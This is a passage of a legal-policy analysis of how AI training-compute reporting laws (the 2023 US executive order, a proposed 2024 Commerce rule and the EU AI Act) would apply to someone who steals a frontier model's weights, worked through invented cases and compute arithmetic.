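# Training-compute reporting laws and frontier AI models acquired by theft

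## Training compute, model weights and the holder who never trained

Training-compute reporting laws place duties on an AI developer once it has used more than a set number of arithmetic operations to train a model. Depending on the law, the developer must notify a government, test the model for dangerous abilities, protect it against theft or report serious incidents. The best-known examples are a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, which set the threshold at 10^26 operations; the EU's AI Act of 2024, which set it at 10^25; and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) of 2025, which set it at 10^26. Each uses the size of the training run to identify the most powerful models.

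Someone can also get such a model by copying one that somebody else trained. A person, firm or state that has a copy of a model it did not train is a holder of that model, and the holders of interest here are thieves. The organisation that trained the model is the developer, which in a theft is the victim. A holder's duties under a compute law depend on the law's wording, which differs a good deal from one law to another.

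### Counting the operations

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a pattern called the architecture. Training sets these numbers. A computer runs data, usually text, through the model, measures the error in the output, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this across trillions of fragments of text. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that process. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point.

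This total is different from a computer's speed, which engineers give in operations per second, though the two are easy to confuse. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with the NVIDIA A100, a chip widely used for AI. An A100 can perform 312 trillion operations per second, so in a week it would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate a single chip would need about 30,000 years to reach 3 × 10^26, which is why developers use tens of thousands of chips at once.

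The European Commission, in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), accepts two ways of estimating the total. One starts from the design of the model. For large language models of the "dense" type, in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text, the approximation is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data (a token is a word or part of a word). The six has a simple origin. Passing one token forward through the model costs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust each parameter costs about four more. Take a model with one trillion parameters and 50 trillion training tokens:

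6 × 10^12 × (5 × 10^13) = 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

For comparison, one of the European Commission's worked examples is a small language model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Its training compute comes to 7.5 × 10^22 floating-point operations, four thousand times less.

The other method estimates compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that peak they achieved. At 50% utilisation, 100,000 of NVIDIA's newer H100 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, would take about 70 days to reach the same 3 × 10^26 operations.

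People disagree more about which compute to count than about how to calculate it. Under the European Commission's approach, the cumulative total includes all compute that contributes to the model's abilities before release. This covers fine-tuning (further training of an existing model, usually with far less compute) and the generation of non-public synthetic training data, even samples the developer discards. If someone builds a model from existing weights, the total also includes the compute used to produce those weights. It excludes compute used for safety tests and failed experiments, as well as the compute that trained a "parent" model used for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to give it similar abilities. SB 53 also adds later fine-tuning to the original run. Heim and Koessler would count only the large initial run, because fine-tuning usually adds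 about 1% and recounting for every fine-tuned version would be a heavy burden for little gain.

None of this gives an exact figure for training compute. The European Commission accepts estimates that are off by up to 30% either way, and the EU Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* lists complex architectures and undeclared training runs among the unsolved problems in measuring compute.

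### What a thief takes

Weights are the numbers that training has fixed. In ordinary usage, "weights" and "parameters" are nearly interchangeable. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs. A model is the weights together with the code to run them, and Heim and Koessler use "model" in the same sense.

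So whoever copies both has everything the training run produced. At two bytes per number, a common format, the weights of the trillion-parameter model above take up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Inference, which means running a trained model to get outputs, needs only the forward pass. That takes roughly 2 × 10^12 operations per token, or 2 × 10^15 for an answer of a thousand tokens. The holder could produce 150 billion such answers before its inference matched the compute of the original training. It would need at least 25 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the weights, compared with 100,000 chips for training. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips for a 10^26 run costs about 70 million dollars, at a price they call optimistic. At the same price, the thief of a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations avoids about 210 million dollars in chip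 rental, plus the cost of salaries and experiments.

The copy has the same training compute as the original, because the figure measures the computation used to produce the weights. But the holder may not know the figure. It can count the parameters in the files, but the formula above also requires the number of training tokens, which the files do not record. An outsider can estimate training compute from the model's test scores. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public records of AI training runs, does this for developers that publish too little, and finds that its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

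### Why lawmakers count compute

A regulator who wants to hear about a risky model before its release needs a measure that is available by then, such as training compute. According to *Recital 112* of the European Union's AI Act, large training runs take planning and an upfront allocation of computing resources, so a company can know before training ends that its model will cross the compute threshold. Scores on tests of ability are available only after training.

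Compute also combines the size of the model and the amount of training data in a single number, so regulators can set one threshold instead of two. The European Commission gives this reason for using a lower threshold of 10^23 operations to help decide which models are general-purpose. Training costs also rise with compute, so a high enough threshold keeps small firms outside the rules. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a run of 10^25 operations costs about 7 million dollars and one of 10^26 about 70 million, more than most start-ups and university groups can afford. The California Legislature included the aim of sparing small firms in its findings, which refer to "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier."

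Heim and Koessler add that outsiders such as cloud companies can check compute use without seeing the developer's secrets, and that a developer cannot easily evade the threshold, because using less compute with the same method produces a weaker model.

These arguments all depend on the holder of a model being the one who trained it. A thief plans no training run, has no training bill that would indicate its resources, and does no training that a cloud company could observe. The claim about dodging fails outright, because a thief gets the model's full abilities without using any training compute. None of this weakens the case for using thresholds to find developers, but that case gives little guidance on holders.

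### A rough guide to danger

Even those who defend using training compute to gauge risk acknowledge that it is imprecise. Heim and Koessler reason that more compute tends to go with lower training error, lower error with greater ability, and greater ability with greater risk. Each of these relationships is loose, so compute is only "a very crude proxy" for risk. They would use a threshold only as a first filter to bring a model to a regulator's attention, and would base most decisions about safety measures on closer tests.

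Critics argue that training compute is a loose proxy for risk. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose latest models at the time fell below 10^26 operations, although US government testers found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls the 10^26 figure arbitrary and notes that outsiders can't easily check it, because the makers of most well-known commercial models do not disclose their training compute. *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, objects that a one-dimensional threshold is a poor fit for an Act originally designed around how people use a system. Developers have also put a great deal of computing power into finding better training methods, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and each improvement reduces the compute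 needed to reach a given level of ability, so a model at that level can fall below a fixed threshold. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that enhancements made after the main training run, which take little compute, can be worth a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

These are good objections, and the one about efficiency grows stronger each year, but they are mostly irrelevant to stolen models. A copy is exactly as capable as its original, so the compute figure is an equally good or bad guide to the capability of both. The problem with theft is linking that figure to a person who has a legal duty.

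### How many models are above the lines

Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 entries from twelve developers. Epoch could not rule out another 22. Only xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, have estimates above 10^26, and Epoch marks the Claude figure as speculative. Several other models on the list, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no numerical estimate. In an explainer written after California passed SB 53, the United States Studies Centre said the law's thresholds then covered three models.

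Later numbers are mostly projections. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects a median of about ten notable models above 10^26 by 2026, around 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. That path implies between ten and thirty models in late 2026, but scenarios for the start of 2027 range from 10 to 80. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) uses a different method and gets similar results, with 90% intervals of 103 to 306 models above 10^25 and 45 to 148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that observers expected tens of models to cross the European threshold of 10^25 within months. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, and Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows roughly fivefold a year.

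The premise that few firms reach the thresholds is therefore becoming less accurate at 10^25 but still roughly holds at 10^26. As more models pass a threshold, there are also more sets of weights worth stealing.

### Three questions for every law

It is useful to ask separately whether the law covers the model, whether it covers the person holding it, and, if it covers both, what that person must do, because a law can easily cover a stolen model but not the person who holds it.

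Whether a thief must report a stolen model depends on what triggers the duty. A law may attach the duty to an act, most importantly training a model above the compute threshold, which a thief who only copies the model has not done. Or it may start from a property of the model, such as having been trained with more than 10^26 operations. A stolen copy shares that property, but the law must still specify who reports. If it names whoever possesses the model, the thief is covered as soon as the copy is complete. If it names whoever supplies the model to others, the thief is covered only on letting someone else use or have the copy. A single law can combine these approaches, using a property to identify the model and an act to identify who must report it.

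### Developer A and holder B

This section applies every law to the same invented facts. Developer A uses 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train the trillion-parameter model from the calculation above. Even if that estimate is off by 30%, the model still exceeds both 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. B then breaks into A's systems and copies the weights and the code. Except in Case 4, B has never trained a model of its own.

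- **Case 1.** B runs the model privately, on its own machines and for its own purposes.
- **Case 2.** B sells access to the model, unchanged, to paying customers.
- **Case 3.** B modifies the model by training it further, with 2 × 10^24, 5 × 10^25 or 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP.
- **Case 4.** B is already a regulated developer because of another model, which it trained itself, and now has A's model too.

The amounts in Case 3 are about 0.7%, 17% and 50% of A's original run. The smallest is ordinary fine-tuning. The middle one exceeds 10^25 by itself and is slightly above 14%, the largest share Heim and Koessler know of apart from one small robotics model. The largest, 1.5 × 10^26, exceeds the 10^26 threshold even if A's training doesn't count towards B's total. Whether it does count depends on each law's wording, and in Case 3 that can determine whether B crosses a threshold.

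In Case 4, B already passes the second question because of its own model, so no one can reply that it is a stranger to the regulator. It is still unclear whether B's duties cover only that model or also the one it stole.

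## The US reporting rule at 10^26 operations, 2023 to 2025

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, published it two days later as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In an executive order the president instructs federal agencies, so this one put no duty directly on AI companies. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from these companies under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president act to keep American industry ready to supply the national defence.

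### Developing a model and possessing a cluster

Section 4.2(a) has one paragraph on models and another on hardware. The paragraph on models, 4.2(a)(i), applies to "companies developing or demonstrating an intent to develop potential dual-use foundation models." The order defines a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters, is useful in a wide range of contexts, and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. The order's examples of such tasks include helping non-experts make biological weapons and automating powerful cyberattacks.

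That definition applies regardless of who has the model. A's trillion-parameter model easily passes the size test, and if it is dangerous enough to pass the performance test, so is B's copy. The order therefore covers the stolen model, but the word "developing" is hard to apply to B, which did not develop the model.

The paragraph on hardware, 4.2(a)(ii), applies much more broadly. It covers companies, individuals and other bodies that "acquire, develop, or possess" a potential large-scale computing cluster. They must report the cluster's location and computing power, regardless of how they obtained the machines or what they do with them. This requirement applies to anyone who possesses enough chips to train a frontier model, but not to someone who possesses only the finished model.

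The order's reporting requirement in section 4.2(a)(i) applies only to companies that develop dual-use foundation models or show that they intend to. These companies must report on their training activities, the results of red-team tests (in which testers attack a model to find its flaws), and "the ownership and possession of the model weights of any dual-use foundation models." Possessing the weights does not by itself require a company to report.

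The surrounding text makes it hard to read "developing" as including acquiring. The hardware paragraph lists acquiring, developing and possessing separately, which would be pointless if developing included the other two. The paragraph on models makes the same distinction in its red-team topics, which include the "development, acquisition, and use of biological weapons." The drafters therefore distinguished making something from acquiring it, and they chose "developing" for models.

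### "Any model that was trained"

The best argument for the contrary reading comes from section 4.2(b), which required the Secretary to define the technical conditions for the models and clusters subject to reporting. Until then, the Secretary was to require compliance for "any model that was trained" with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. The quoted wording does not specify who did the training. B's copy is a model that was trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, so on this reading B must comply.

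The past tense gives this reading some support, because it suggests that the drafters had finished models in mind as well as current projects. The reading also fits the order's focus on who possesses the weights, since a government that wants to know where dangerous models are would surely want to know about a copy held by an outsider.

The argument still fails because 4.2(b) does not specify who must report. It requires compliance with "these reporting requirements", meaning those in 4.2(a), and 4.2(a)(i) describes the companies that must comply. The hardware threshold has the same form. It applies to "any computing cluster" above a certain size and does not mention an owner, yet no one would conclude that the words "acquire, develop, or possess" in 4.2(a)(ii) had no effect. The past tense does not imply that anyone else had to report, because developers had to report "on an ongoing basis"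 and include test results for models they had finished.

The phrase determines which models count but not who must report on them. It does matter for a holder who trains the stolen model further, because that holder is arguably developing a model whose total training compute exceeds 10^26 operations.

### The survey and the proposed rule

The Commerce Department read the order the same way. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, its Bureau of Industry and Security issued a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. Because the survey went only to companies the bureau already knew about, a thief that had not done its own training run would have been unlikely to receive it.

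The Bureau then proposed a standing rule, which the Federal Register (2024) published on 11 September. Its regulatory text, a new section 702.7, would have required a "covered U.S. person" to email the Bureau each quarter about any "applicable activities" it was carrying out or planned to carry out within six months. These activities were conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations and acquiring, developing or "coming into possession of" a large computing cluster.

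| | Who reports on a model | Who reports on a cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Order of 2023 | A company that develops, or shows an intent to develop, a potential dual-use foundation model | Anyone who acquires, develops or possesses it |
| Proposed rule of 2024 | A US person who conducts, or plans within six months, a training run above 10^26 operations | A US person who acquires, develops or comes into possession of it, or plans to within six months |

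For models, the proposed rule was clearer than the order and in one way narrower. It covered conducting a training run of that size, which is more definite than "developing" a model. The Bureau also dropped the performance test from the trigger, so a large enough training run would count for any AI model, even a harmless one. It left models trained on biological data to a separate survey. The phrase "coming into possession of", which would cover theft, applies only to hardware.

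After a person notified the Bureau, the Bureau would send questions. The person would have 30 calendar days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven to answer requests for clarification. The questions had to cover the order's three topics, including the ownership and possession of weights, and anything else that bore on safety, reliability or national security. The person would also have to report every quarter, if only to affirm that it had no applicable activities, until it had affirmed this for seven quarters in a row.

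The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies would exceed the reporting thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It expected reporting to take all new respondents together about 5,000 hours a year.

One of the Bureau's stated reasons for collecting test results was to make sure that developers had adequate safeguards against the theft of their models by foreign adversaries or non-state actors. But it planned to get its information from the developer, as the party with something to protect, and section 702.7 places no duty on whoever ends up with a stolen copy.

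Many thieves would have been outside the rule in any case, because they were not covered US persons. The definition included US citizens and permanent residents, entities organised under US law (with their foreign branches), and any individual located in the United States. It would include a hacker in California of any nationality, but not a foreign intelligence service or a company organised and operating abroad. The rule's definition set this limit. The Defense Production Act clause that the Bureau quoted allows the president to require reports from "any person", although the Bureau justified its use of the Act by the needs of the US industrial base.

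### How many chips make a reportable cluster

Possessing hardware triggers a report, so the holder of a stolen model might have to report its machines even if it did not have to report the model. This would depend on how many chips it takes to run the model.

Both the order and the proposed rule set the cluster threshold as a speed, 10^20 operations per second. The order also required the machines to be in a single data centre, on a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. The proposed rule raised the network speed to 300 gigabits and left out the single data centre. What counts is the theoretical maximum, so it makes no difference how hard the owner works the chips. The number of chips needed is

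N = R / s

where R is the threshold and s the peak speed of one chip. For the H100, at 989 trillion operations per second,

N = 10^20 / (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 101,000 chips.

It would take about 320,000 of the older A100 chips, which run at 312 trillion operations per second, or about 40,000 of a newer chip two and a half times as fast as the H100. These speeds are for 16-bit numbers, the two-byte format in the example. Chips run faster on shorter formats, and neither text specifies a format, so the true count could be lower.

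A cluster exactly at the reporting threshold, running at full speed, would complete 10^26 operations, the threshold for training runs, in slightly under 12 days. The hardware paragraph therefore covers people who could carry out a reportable training run within weeks. But the 100,000 H100s that trained A's model in the example fall about 1% short of the cluster threshold, so A would have had to report the training but not the machines.

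B needs at least 25 H100s to hold the weights. Their combined peak is about 2.5 × 10^16 operations per second, one four-thousandth of the threshold for a reportable cluster. A large commercial service wouldn't reach the threshold either. If B ran 10,000 H100s, their combined peak would be a tenth of it. Inference tends to use chips inefficiently, so suppose B gets only 10% of that peak. At 2 × 10^12 operations per token, it could still generate about 500,000 tokens per second, or some 43 million thousand-token answers a day.

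If B rents its chips, it is also unclear whether B "possesses" them. The order's separate plan to make cloud companies report foreign customers would not have filled the gap, because it covered only customers who rented computing power to train a large model.

### The four cases

In **Case 1**, B runs the model privately on a few dozen chips, develops nothing and conducts no training run. B would have owed no report under the order or the proposed rule.

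The result is the same in **Case 2**, which is more surprising because B is now selling a stolen frontier model to the public. The risks of misuse are much the same as if A were selling it, or worse if B has removed A's safeguards, but neither text imposes any duty on a company for supplying a model. B would have to report only if it bought enough chips to pass the cluster threshold, and then only about the cluster, unless the Bureau asked follow-up questions about weights.

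In **Case 3** the two texts lead to different results. Under the order, B's further training produces a model with a total of 3.02, 3.5 or 4.5 × 10^26 operations, depending on the size of B's run. If B is a company, and if changing an existing model counts as developing one, all three versions are above the threshold and B must report, even for ordinary fine-tuning, because the order set no minimum amount of training for a developer and did not exclude training done by someone else. But this reading would also have required a report from every firm that fine-tuned a freely available model above 10^26 operations, and it is hard to believe that the drafters wanted that.

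The proposed rule avoids that result by counting the run. Its definition of training includes fine-tuning, so B's run is covered whatever B calls it, but only the operations B itself performs count toward the threshold. Runs of 2 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^25 operations are below the threshold and need no report. A run of 1.5 × 10^26 is above it, and B would have to notify the Bureau once it planned to start within six months. A cluster of 50,000 H100s, which would not itself be reportable, could complete that run in about 70 days at half its peak speed.

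**Case 4** is the only one in which the rule's wording could lead B to disclose an unmodified stolen copy. B must notify the Bureau because of a model it trained itself. The Bureau must then ask about possession of the weights of "any" dual-use foundation models, which, read literally, includes A's. B could reply that the questions concern only the model it reported. That argument might succeed, but the Bureau was free to add its own questions and could have ruled it out with one sentence.

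Even so, B might not have had to report the theft, depending on when it happened. Suppose B answers the questions in May, steals A's weights in June and starts no new training run. In its next email, due on 15 July, B has to state whether it has any applicable activities. Stealing a model isn't one, so B could truthfully affirm that it has none, and an affirmation brings no new questions. In its own explanation, the Bureau instead describes this duty as affirming that there were no "additions, updates, or changes" to the information in the company's last report. Under that version, B would have to reveal the theft, since it now possesses weights it did not possess in May. But the regulatory text, which is what would have bound B, does not contain those words.

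### Revocation and what came after

President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The law firm Linklaters, in *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*, interprets the revocation as a sign that the administration wanted to regulate AI more lightly.

The proposed rule seems never to have become final. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, listed it as unfinished in November 2024, two months before the revocation. An online tracker's copy of the Bureau of Industry and Security's proposal, which has the same title, still had no final rule attached in February 2026. This is thin evidence, and the Bureau may have formally withdrawn the proposal at some point. The revocation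 removed the order, which was one of the proposal's stated legal bases. It did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could in principle order a new survey if the Act's powers were still in force.

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which covers models based on their ability at cyber operations rather than their training compute (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring that ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides when a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly bars reading the section that sets up this arrangement as authority for compulsory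 licensing or approval of new models.

Measuring ability directly works fairly well for stolen models, because nobody needs to reconstruct a copy's training history. But the framework is voluntary and meant for developers, so B doesn't have to report anything in any of the four cases. The order's aims include protecting American intellectual property from theft. It also directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. That could apply to B if it used AI to break in or uses A's model to attack others, but B still wouldn't have to tell anyone about the model.

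The order gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to design the framework. Outsiders still could not check its details on 9 September, when the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), organised by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, urged the president to publish it.

Later that month, on 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of its wording. The companies promise to monitor their models during training and deployment, to have an internal team and an outside auditor check that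 the monitoring works, and to have a board committee oversee this work. The auditors report their findings to that committee, not to the government.

The accord is addressed to "every company that is training and deploying frontier models", but B in Case 2 deploys without training. This makes little difference because B has not signed the accord and would not be bound by it if it had. According to the accord, it may one day make sense to turn these steps into law. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that an executive order issued the same day told the government to propose a federal definition of "Super Intelligence" within 60 days. Such a definition could eventually replace 10^26 operations as the test for identifying models, but someone would still have to decide who reports on them.

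Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress in July 2026, using the same threshold as the earlier rule. The bill covers only developers who train models above 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). They would have to report incidents and submit to independent audits. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a frontier developer's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

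Based on these descriptions, the bill would not apply to B in Cases 1 and 2, and the 2024 rule similarly would not have applied. In Case 4, where B is already a frontier developer, the emergency power might cover B's internal use of A's model, because Crowell & Moring's summary does not limit the power to models the developer trained itself.

None of this is law. Trahan is reworking the bill after elections that gave Democrats majorities in both chambers of the next Congress, and she may go ahead without Obernolte, according to a report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would expand the reporting of safety incidents, but its full text was not yet public on 29 November. On 2 December, states were still regulating "in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States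 Take Lead on AI Regulation*). For now, no general federal rule requires even A to report a training run because it passed 10^26 operations.

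## The EU AI Act from 2024: when the holder of a copied model is its provider

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. The US reporting rules applied to training a model. The AI Act is mainly a product law, so it applies to supplying something to the EU market, wherever in the world the supplier is. B in Case 2, who sells a stolen model to the public, would not have had to report anything to the US government. The AI Act could apply to B, but its duties fall on the model's "provider", and the Act's definition of that word fits a thief poorly.

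The Act has one set of rules for AI systems, which are finished products such as chatbots or hiring tools, and another for the general-purpose AI models that such products run on. Training compute matters only under the rules for models, which have applied since 2 August 2025. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. There are exemptions for some open-source models. Providers of the most capable models must also notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

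### The presumption at 10^25 operations

Article 51 classifies a model as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have such capabilities when its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations.

This test is based on the compute used to train the model, with no reference to who did the training. A's model, trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, is at thirty times the threshold, and so is B's copy. If B trains the copy further, the total rises, because the Commission counts the compute used to produce any existing weights that go into a new model.

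A provider can challenge the presumption under Article 52(2) by arguing that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The European Commission puts the burden of proof on the provider and does not accept safeguards as a reason. B could more plausibly argue that its model is out of date, because the Commission does not treat "high-impact" as a fixed level and a model stolen today could fall behind the most advanced ones in a few years. But the Commission also considers how far the training compute exceeds the threshold, and a factor of thirty would count against B.

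Article 51(3) requires the Commission to change the threshold when technology makes that necessary. The Commission had not changed it by the summer of 2026, when the EU amended the Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act as it stood on 30 July, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), still gives the threshold in Article 51(2) as 10^25. The Commission's guidelines on who counts as a provider date from 18 July 2025, and the Commission has promised to review them as providers and regulators gain experience.

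So the Act covers the stolen model. It is much harder to show that it covers B.

### Developing a model, or having one developed

Under Article 3(3), a provider is a person, company, public authority or other body that develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and then markets it "under its own name or trademark", whether for payment or free of charge. A lone hacker, a company and a foreign intelligence agency could all be providers. It is harder to decide whether the holder of a copied model has done what the definition requires.

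B did not develop A's model. The words "has ... developed" here refer to commissioning a model, not to having developed one in the past. In the European Commission's example, one firm gets another to develop a model on its behalf and then puts it on the market. A did not develop anything on B's behalf. The Commission's other examples are a firm that markets its own model, a firm that uploads its own model to someone else's online repository, and a consortium that has a model developed for it. In the repository example, the developer is the provider and the repository is not, which suggests that passing on a finished model isn't enough to make someone its provider. A website that hosted B's stolen files would not become the model's provider merely by hosting them.

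B could do some engineering of its own without being a developer in any useful sense. To run a trillion-parameter model, it has to set up the hardware and write software to handle requests, and it may compress the weights to fit on fewer chips. The Commission treats a model's lifecycle as beginning with the large initial training run, which A carried out. It considers later changes by another party under a separate rule on modification, and compression uses little or no training compute.

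The "own name or trademark" requirement could, oddly, make a thief who is honest about where the model came from less likely to count as a provider than one who hides it. B meets the requirement if it sells the model as its own product. If B instead advertises it on a criminal forum as A's model, which would probably attract more buyers, B is using A's name and arguably does not meet the requirement.

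### Selling a model that is already on the market

A provider must also place the model on the market, which Article 3(9) defines as "the first making available" of a model on the EU market. Making a model available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, even at no charge. The European Commission lists many ways to do this, including through an application programming interface (API, which lets other software use the model), a download, a physical copy, a cloud service, a web chatbot or a mobile app. In **Case 2**, B sells access to the unchanged model, so it is clearly supplying the model in the EU if it has customers there.

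Whether B is the first to make the model available in the EU depends on what counts as the same model. Suppose A already sells access to its model there. If "a general-purpose AI model" means the model as a design, A has already made it available and B is not the first. If each copy counts separately, B's copy is new to the market. EU product law usually applies to individual items, so a toaster made today must comply even if the maker has sold the same design for years. But the Commission describes a model as one and the same throughout its development, market availability and use, which fits the design reading better.

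On that reading, B is only a reseller. The Act regulates resellers as "importers" and "distributors", but in Osborne Clarke's text both definitions cover AI systems, not models. The rules for models contain no separate role for someone who resells an unchanged model.

The Act may also not cover a free leak. If B posts the weights online to embarrass A, it may not be acting in the course of a commercial activity, so it would not be making the model available in the legal sense. B would then not need the Act's exemption for open-source models. It could not use the exemption anyway, because the exemption does not extend to the duties for models with systemic risk and requires a licence, which B has no right to grant.

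### When the developer has kept out of the EU

One passage in the guidelines treats someone who neither developed nor modified a model as its provider. Suppose A sells its model only in the United States, and an American app maker buys access, builds the model into an app and launches it in France. Under paragraph 58 of the guidelines, the model reaches the EU market when the app does, and the app maker is the model's provider. The European Commission explains that it wants all general-purpose models used in the EU to comply with the Act.

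Under paragraph 59, A is responsible by default, as the original developer. But if A has ruled out distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", for example in its terms of sale, the app maker becomes the model's provider instead.

If the app maker is instead B, who stole the model and launches its own app in the EU, the result depends on what A has done.

| A's position | Who would be the model's provider |
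|---|---|
| A already supplies the model in the EU | A |
| A supplies it elsewhere and has clearly excluded the EU | B |
| A supplies it elsewhere and has not excluded the EU | A |
| A has never released it and has made no statement about the EU | A, on a literal reading |

The second row is sensible because B brought the model into the EU and is held responsible for it. The first is defensible too, because A is already the provider and the Commission should have A's notification. But the Commission would have no information about B's copy, such as where it runs and whether B has removed the safeguards.

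The last two rows are hard to defend because they would make A responsible for a product that a thief launched in a market A had not entered. In the fourth row, A was not offering the model to anyone, so it had no reason to write a clause excluding the EU. One could argue that keeping the weights secret excludes the EU more clearly than any contract could. That would make B the provider, which is the fairer result, but this reading stretches a passage about the terms on which a developer supplies its model.

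The passage was written for lawful supply and does not strictly apply to theft. Paragraph 58 begins with a developer that "makes the model available" to another firm, whereas B took the model without A's consent. Article 3(68) of the Act similarly defines a "downstream provider" as a firm that builds a model into a system, where the model comes either from the firm itself or from another entity "based on contractual relations", and B has no contract with A.

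Without some analogy to paragraph 59, however, a model that A never released could have no provider in the EU, even while thousands of Europeans used it through B's app. A court would have good reason to avoid that result. But particularly before upholding a fine, it would also have to take seriously the definition of a provider as someone who develops the model or has it developed. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. B's position is weakest where it sells an app under its own brand and A has expressly excluded the EU.

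Paragraph 59 is also limited to a firm that builds the model into a system. If B sells just the weights to a European company that builds the app, the company fits that description better than B does.

B is the provider of its own app because it developed the app, regardless of who provides the model. Osborne Clarke's text of Article 50 requires a chatbot's provider to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, and to mark the chatbot's output as artificial in a machine-detectable form. These duties would bind B, but they do not depend on compute and would not give the Commission any information about the model.

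### Private use that counts as supply

The Act is about supply, but it may still cover **Case 1**, in which B keeps the model to itself. Under the last item on the European Commission's list of examples, a model also counts as placed on the market when its owner uses it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of natural persons in the EU.

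The example covers only some private holders. It would include a bank that used the stolen model to decide on loans in Spain and a software company that used it to write programs it sells in Germany, but not an individual who used it to answer personal questions. A criminal group that used it to sort through Europeans' stolen medical records would clearly affect their rights, although the Commission is very unlikely to have had such a group in mind when it referred to "internal processes".

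The Commission's example is hard to reconcile with Article 3(10), which requires someone to supply the model. A bank that runs a model in its own offices does not supply it to anyone. Even if the Commission is right, its example shows only that the model is on the market. The bank still did not develop the model or have it developed, so on the Act's wording the bank is not its provider.

The bank may be a "deployer", the Act's term for anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional activity. Deployers have their own duties, which depend on how they use the system. On the better reading of the Act, the compute threshold places no duties on B in Case 1.

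### Training the stolen model further

B is in a different position in **Case 3**, because someone who changes a model enough has made a new one. The Act says little about when this happens, so the European Commission has a rule for "downstream modifiers", who are people who change a model and are neither its original provider nor acting on that provider's behalf. This definition fits B directly. The Commission also suggests that control over the weights may help to show who made a modification, and B has full control over its copy.

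A modifier becomes a provider only by changing the model significantly, whether in how general it is, in what it can do or in the systemic risk it poses. As an indication of such a change, the Commission uses compute. The modifier is over the line if

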